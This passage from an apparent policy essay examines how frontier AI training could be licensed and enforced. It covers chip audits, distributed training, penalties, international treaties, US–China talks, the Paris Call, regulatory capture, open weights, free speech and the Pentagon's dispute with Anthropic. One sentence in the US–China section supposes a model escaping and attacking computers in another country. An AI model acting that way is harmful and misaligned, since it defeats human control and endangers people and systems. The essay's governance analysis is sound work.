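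Belfield therefore suggests that auditors also check how the largest data centres use their chips. In one scheme, the auditor sends a small mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. If a company secretly uses 5 percent of its chips for training, an auditor who tests 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is being used this way. The auditor learns nothing about the company's data, but cannot tell whether a chip that responded late was training a model or serving customers. The auditor also cannot test chips that the company never declared.

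Electricity use can help reveal undeclared chips. A power company will notice a new customer that wants 40 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, an equally capable model will need only about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts two years later. A site that size would look like many ordinary data centres.

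A developer could also spread its training over several sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre in 2023, but each was large enough to find. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a start-up, used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the run in the example. In 2025 the company used scattered computers for reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because each computer can attempt problems by itself and send back the results.

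If a company divided 29,000 chips among 30 sites, each site would have fewer than 1,000 and use little more than a megawatt. The authority would then need to know about fairly small data centres, as it would under ControlAI's plan. Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training would greatly weaken the case for his proposals.

Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips and compare the computer logs with the company's reports. But they need to know which sites to visit, and the company may prepare for the inspection. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro over servers that allegedly went to China. They said the defendants had put thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse to fool inspectors. Inspectors who test machines instead of only counting them would be much harder to fool.

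### Whistleblowers

Employees know things that a power meter cannot detect, such as whether managers lied about the purpose of a training run. If 200 people know about an illegal run and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the authority has about an 87 percent chance of receiving at least one report. If only ten people know, the chance is about 10 percent. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful against large companies, and become less useful as AI lets smaller teams do the work.

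Employees also need to be able to report violations safely to the authority. An engineer on a secret government AI project would be in much the same position as the Soviet whaling inspectors, and might have to report the project to a foreign country to get it stopped.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can sometimes avoid most of the computation by distillation, or training on another model's answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with its R1 model, which made them much better at reasoning. The same month, a Stanford-led team published a smaller experiment called s1, which trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and made the model considerably better at mathematics.

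No authority would notice a 26-minute training run. But both teams started with models that others had already trained at great expense, and a copy usually does not surpass the original in every area. Distillation helps a company catch up with the frontier more than it helps it get there first.

The original developer has the best chance of noticing when someone collects a model's answers on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A licence could require developers to look for such activity and report it. That would not help with an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded it can generate as many answers as they like in private.

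### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by training without a licence, and the authority catches one such company in four. If four companies try it, they gain $8 billion in total and only one is punished. The penalty must therefore exceed $8 billion to make evasion unprofitable on average. If the company that is caught must also give up its $2 billion gain, a fine of more than $6 billion is enough.

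Current and proposed penalties are far smaller. The European Union's maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, would reach $8 billion only for a company with turnover of about $267 billion. At the minimum rate in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, $1 million a day, a developer would take about 22 years to owe that much. A small developer could not pay $8 billion.

Better detection and faster collection both reduce the penalty required. If the authority caught three companies in four, a penalty above $2.7 billion would be enough. If a company had five years to pay and could earn 10 percent a year by investing its illegal profits in the meantime, the fine would have to be almost $13 billion to deter it.

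Revoking a company's licence can be a much larger punishment than a fine. If a developer expects $40 billion in future profits from its licensed business and would gain $2 billion by cheating, a one-in-four chance of losing those profits costs it $10 billion on average, five times the gain. But revocation does not deter a company that never had a licence. A government might also hesitate to close a developer whose models its hospitals and armed forces use every day, and the developer would know this. The authority could make its threat more credible by letting such a company keep running its approved models but forbidding it to train new ones for a year.

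Criminal liability can deter a manager whose company has no money left to lose. Shareholders can pay a manager's fine, but they can't serve a manager's prison sentence. But prosecutors would have to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, which would be difficult if the case depended on an engineer's estimate of how much computation a run would need. The threat of prison could also make employees hide honest mistakes that the authority would want reported.

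A sensible law would probably reserve prison for people who knowingly trained without a licence or lied to inspectors, and use fines and suspensions for other breaches. It could also punish data centre owners who ignored obvious signs of an illegal run. These owners often have more money than their customers and are well placed to stop a run in progress.

### Certifying countries

A national authority can do little about a developer in another country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards, and each country's own regulator would apply them to its developers. The organisation would check whether each country had adequate laws and enforced them.

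Countries would then refuse to import goods made with uncertified AI anywhere in the supply chain. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries. A country might eventually have to adopt these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. This is a clever answer to a common problem with sanctions, that each country wants the others to bear the cost. A country that kept trading with an uncertified partner would risk losing its own access to the market.

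The proposal borrows from international bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. If countries were certified, national regulators could protect their companies' secrets, because foreign inspectors would not normally need to see a model's weights. But the import rule could be very difficult to enforce. A customs officer examining a car's brakes cannot tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country used an unlicensed model to design them. Governments could more easily ban the AI services themselves.

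### An inspection agency and control of chips

Belfield's plan relies more on hardware. National regulators would first require notice of frontier training runs, then risk assessments and possibly advance permission. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor the national regulatory systems and eventually help inspect data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.

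The chip agreement would begin with a register of serial numbers. Later stages would add records of every transfer, random audits and features built into the chips, possibly including location tracking. Countries would accept oversight of their AI in return for chips, much as most countries agreed under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear energy.

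This gives a country without a chip industry a strong reason to join, but China has much less reason because it is building its own, partly in response to American export controls. Chips also keep working after a country leaves an agreement. Unless the chips needed regular permission to keep running, a country could stock up for several years and then withdraw.

### Treaties with a limit on training

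*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published from 2023 to early 2025. Most would regulate models above a compute threshold, which is as low as 10^21 operations in some proposals. Some would let only a joint international laboratory train models above a second, higher threshold. Tolga Bilge's proposal would also ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That is only slightly more than the 2 × 10^25 that Belfield gives for GPT-4, a 2023 model, so the ban would now cover many ordinary commercial models.

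Scholefield and her co-authors propose a less restrictive treaty. Developers above a threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This power to pause would make the system work much like licensing, although developers might be able to start training without prior approval.

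MIRI, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, published a stricter draft in November 2025. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and require countries to put any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. At 40 percent efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. The low limit on cluster size would therefore solve much of the problem of training across many small sites, unless a developer could secretly link dozens of unregistered clusters. Like ControlAI's limit, it would also cover many universities and businesses.

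### The failures seen in whaling

Whaling countries could object to any new limit that hurt them. Trager's plan would avoid this problem if a country had to accept all the minimum standards or lose its certification. But countries with leading developers could still insist on weak standards before they joined, as the whaling countries did with quotas. The power to pause development that Scholefield et al. propose would have little effect if a government could object to each pause.

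A small country would suffer badly from leaving either Trager's or Belfield's plan, since it would lose chips, customers or both, much as Japan stood to lose its American fishing rights. China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, would lose the least by leaving, because it is much harder to imagine most of the world refusing Chinese goods because a Chinese factory had used uncertified AI, or refusing American software for the same reason.

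Trager's plan covers only civilian AI, so its exemption could be much larger than the whaling convention's exemption for research. The plan defines civilian AI as all AI except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. A government could therefore move its best developers into a military project and train whatever it liked. The plan excludes military AI on the expectation that arms control will take longer, which is realistic, but the exclusion would leave the most dangerous projects without outside oversight.

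Counting chips would avoid some arguments about whether a project was really research or civilian, because a chip uses the same electricity in either case. Inspectors would still need access to the buildings that house the chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives little reason for optimism about access, as it does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to open their weapons sites to inspectors.

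These proposals could avoid self-inspection more easily than the other failures. Under Trager's plan, national regulators would monitor the companies and the international organisation would monitor the regulators. That should reveal a regulator that lacked staff or legal powers, but it might not reveal one that deliberately filed false reports, as the Soviet Union did about its whaling. The organisation could also monitor companies directly, but only in countries that asked it to, so a country that wanted to hide violations could avoid this monitoring by not requesting it.

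Belfield's agency would have better evidence, because its inspectors could compare a company's reports with the serial numbers, electricity bills and machines at a site. The network of safety institutes would need a rule that no institute could approve its own country's developers. It should also avoid pairing countries that have a reason to protect each other, as the whaling observer scheme did. American and Chinese inspectors would probably be more suspicious of each other, though each government would worry that the other's inspectors were spies.

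### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have not agreed to anything like this. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. That same week, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

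Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that countries should first agree on something simple, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They could then build systems to verify each other's promises, and later a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

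After Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

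The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on advanced chip sales to China. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

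An incident channel is a form of notification, so it would not let either country inspect or stop the other's training. It could still help if a model escaped and attacked computers in the other country, because a quick warning might keep that country from treating the attack as an act of war. Officials who used the channel for several years might also learn whether they could believe each other's reports, which they would need to know before agreeing to limits.

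### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. The list was still open, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed.

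The signatories promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results. Developers promised to install mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

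These commitments cover more stages of development than a release licence would, but they don't require signatories to ask permission for anything. The declaration also sets no common limit on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the Paris Call, like the whaling convention of 1931, lacks some of the participants whose restraint would matter most.

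The declaration also leaves safety standards to national authorities and has no international inspectors. The Dutch government's copy lists verification among the urgent priorities, but that word is missing from the Canadian copy published the day before. For incidents, the signatories agreed to share information and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

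## Competition, free speech and government discretion

Some opponents of licensing fear an effective authority more than a weak one, because an authority strong enough to find a secret training run could also decide which companies may compete and perhaps influence what their models output.

### The cost of entry

Much of the cost of a licence is the same for every applicant. Suppose an application costs $10 million in testing, legal and security work. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Delay also hurts the start-up more, because it may have nothing else to sell while it waits.

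In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages by about 15 percent and reduced employment by about 29 percent. They estimated that it reduced the total benefit to workers and customers by about 12 percent, even after allowing for better service.

Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, studied states that changed their rules on what nurse practitioners could do without a doctor. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent, with no visible effect on infant deaths. This is good evidence that licences can raise prices without improving safety. But a study like this could not detect the benefit of preventing a catastrophe that might happen once in fifty years.

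High-risk medical devices are a closer comparison. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek FDA approval for a new type of device waited about seven months, or 34 percent, longer than the next one. Small firms were less likely to go first. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approval was faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines. That supports the complaint, reported by Stan, that smaller developers mostly did not get to see the White House's unpublished framework.

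A law can exempt small developers, and few companies can train a frontier model anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also building frontier models. A $10 million application would add little to the costs of a developer that needs $900 million of chips for a training run. The exemption would have to change as the technology improves, though, because a fixed compute threshold would eventually cover small companies too.

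### Wheeler's experience with radio licences

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, calls a licence "an anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment" in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024). The FCC regulates US communications and oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies.

The government originally expected broadcasters to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices in return for their licences. According to Wheeler, the industry got many of these duties weakened or removed. Licences gave companies economic power, which they turned into political power and used to protect their businesses.

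The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, because a radio licence has to exclude other stations from the same frequency in the same place, while an AI authority could license every developer that met its conditions. The greater worry from Wheeler's evidence is that AI companies could also lobby later to remove their duties while keeping the rules that exclude newcomers.

Wheeler still wants a new federal agency and enforceable standards, but he wants them to cover everyone who offers AI, not only the largest developers. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio signals. But many devices that emit radio signals need certification before sale, so this example is closer to a product licence than he suggests. Companies could also lobby the agency he proposes.

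### Regulatory capture

A regulator's staff can come to favour companies without taking bribes. They may rely on a company's engineers to explain its product, or hope to work there one day. They also hear from the company every week but rarely from the public. An AI authority would be particularly vulnerable because so many AI experts work for developers. In June, Anthropic promised staff and computing power for government testers. That was useful, but testers who depend on a company's help may find it harder to refuse its next model.

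*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied American patent examiners. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. The resulting patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

Moving to industry does not always have this effect. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers for the US financial markets regulator who later joined law firms defending companies against it had generally been tougher in its cases. Winning may have shown employers their skill. An official who approves AI models would be more like a patent examiner, since the easiest way to please a future employer would be to approve its models.

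An agency's other responsibilities can also affect how strictly it regulates. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied banks that federal and state officials were required to take turns examining. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often. State examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy and sometimes had fewer resources, but the paper found no sign that hopes of a bank job explained the difference. The three main bills in Congress would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, so its officials might feel a similar pressure to be lenient.

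Several rules could reduce the danger. Congress could set application fees, so that no company could bargain over the budget of the people judging its model. Another rule could require officials to wait a year before joining a company whose application they had handled, though a longer ban might discourage engineers from taking government jobs. A second team could repeat some of the tests without knowing the first team's results.

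The authority should also publish its reasons for approvals, not just refusals, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A captured regulator does most of its damage by approving applications, and a company that gets its licence has no reason to complain. The evidence that capture happens is stronger than the evidence that any of these rules prevents it.

### Open-weight developers and Chinese models

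A release licence would be hardest on open-weight developers. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, says many safety proposals assume that one company builds a product, distributes it and governs how people use it. A collaborative project may have nobody who can promise to do all three. Open-source developers have persuaded California legislators to change bills based on this mistaken assumption, but Slater warns that taking part in lawmaking requires legal and technical expertise.

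If fewer developers published their weights, start-ups that cannot afford to train a model would be worse off, as would researchers who need to examine one from the inside. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers might be too. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, adds activists living under authoritarian governments to this list. A company can cut off their access to a chatbot or hand over their conversations, but it cannot do either if they run the model on their own laptops.

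In the summer of 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open weights and asking for targeted rules instead of sweeping restrictions. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights because it sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

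American restrictions might also send users to Chinese models. Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A congressional report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American users of Chinese models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The congressional report recommends keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but this would not stop criminals from downloading them.

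If an American developer wants to publish a model that is no more dangerous than a Chinese one already online, refusing permission would protect almost nobody, and some of the developer's customers would use the Chinese model instead. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, likewise warned that the risks of open weights would persist under American restrictions if other countries did not impose their own.

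Refusing a licence for an American open-weight model is more useful if the model is well ahead of anything people can already download. Hedlin cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Keeping a frontier model's weights private might therefore delay attackers by about half a year. A licensing authority should compare each open-weight model with those already available, and be strict only when the new one would add a dangerous capability.

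### Permission to publish

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Readers can still judge an article if the government punishes the newspaper after publication, but they may never see it if the newspaper needs a licence to publish. A licence to release model weights could raise the same objection if publishing weights is a form of speech.

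The best-known of the 1990s cases on encryption software began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish either the program or his paper about it. According to the legal publication Lawfare, a district court held that the paper and the program's source code, which programmers can read, were both speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court.

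In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the algorithms used to train a model are probably speech, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think the weights probably are not, for much the same reasons LawAI gives. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a law can restrict weights for what they do rather than for what they express.

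In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) defends broad protection for what models write. He argues that people have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards. His argument is more convincing for a chatbot's answers than for a file of model weights, but a licence that depended on the answers would affect both.

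Much would depend on what the authority tested. Unlike a requirement to store weights securely, a test that fails a model for explaining how to make a virus regulates the content of the model's output, so a court might ask whether the rule served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think a rule against help with biological weapons could meet that standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. A court would almost certainly strike down a test like China's for "socialist core values".

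In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because a court could otherwise strike down the system after companies and officials had spent years setting it up. Mark and Scher draw four safeguards from earlier cases on licensing speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts for applicants, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. These safeguards may be unnecessary if the rule does not depend on the content of the model's output.

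The last safeguard conflicts with the usual idea of a licence because it would make the government, rather than the applicant, prove its case. When the evidence was unclear, as with the imaginary model Heron, the government would probably lose. Congress could compromise by requiring the developer to provide all the evidence and the authority to explain why that evidence justified a refusal. The model would stay private in the meantime, but only until a fixed deadline.

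A training licence is probably much easier to defend than a ban on publishing AI research, because it restricts the use of a data centre without stopping anyone from publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. One justice wrote that the damage from publication would have to be "direct, immediate, and irreparable". A judge did block a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An authority that tried to censor AI research might also find that someone else had published it. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

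### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even a lawful power to refuse a licence could help an official punish a critic. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government might do this, although it was about buying AI rather than licensing it.

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Later that year the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company said Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

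The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

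Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memo, written after two of them. Officials had first suggested that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude on military systems, but later conceded that it lacked the access to do so and that Claude was no riskier than other models. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust a company that had criticised them in the press. Lin found that the government had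 illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given the company no chance to respond beforehand and broken the procurement law. She said the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September. It held by two votes to one that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under that law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority thought balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. At the hearing in May, one of the majority judges had called Claude "a fundamental black box", and the judge who later dissented had called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

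On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It said in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The appeals ruling stands while the request is pending. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

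Lin's findings are more persuasive about the government's motives because they rest on what officials wrote and did at the time, but the appeals ruling is more worrying for a licensing law. Every frontier model is partly a black box, so an official who disliked a company could always cite that risk, and judges might defer to the official. The penalty could also be much larger, since the Pentagon's label cost Anthropic government and defence business, while refusing a release licence could keep its new model from every customer.

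The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warns that a president could also give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or approve models faster for a company in which his family had invested. Officials might secretly demand changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction, and perhaps to give itself the power to overturn one. But congressional votes on particular models could lead developers to lobby for their own releases.

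Supporters of licensing can reply that the government did all this to Anthropic without a licensing law. A statute could make abuse harder by requiring the authority to apply the same published tests to every developer. It could also give the decision to officials whom the president could not dismiss at will, if the Supreme Court allowed that. But the statute would have to limit the older powers too. Otherwise the commerce secretary could send an export letter the day after the authority approved a model.

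Court review would also need to be much faster. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the label while it decided Anthropic's case, and it took more than six months even though it had expedited the case. If a company needed six months to win a licensing case, its model might no longer be worth releasing.
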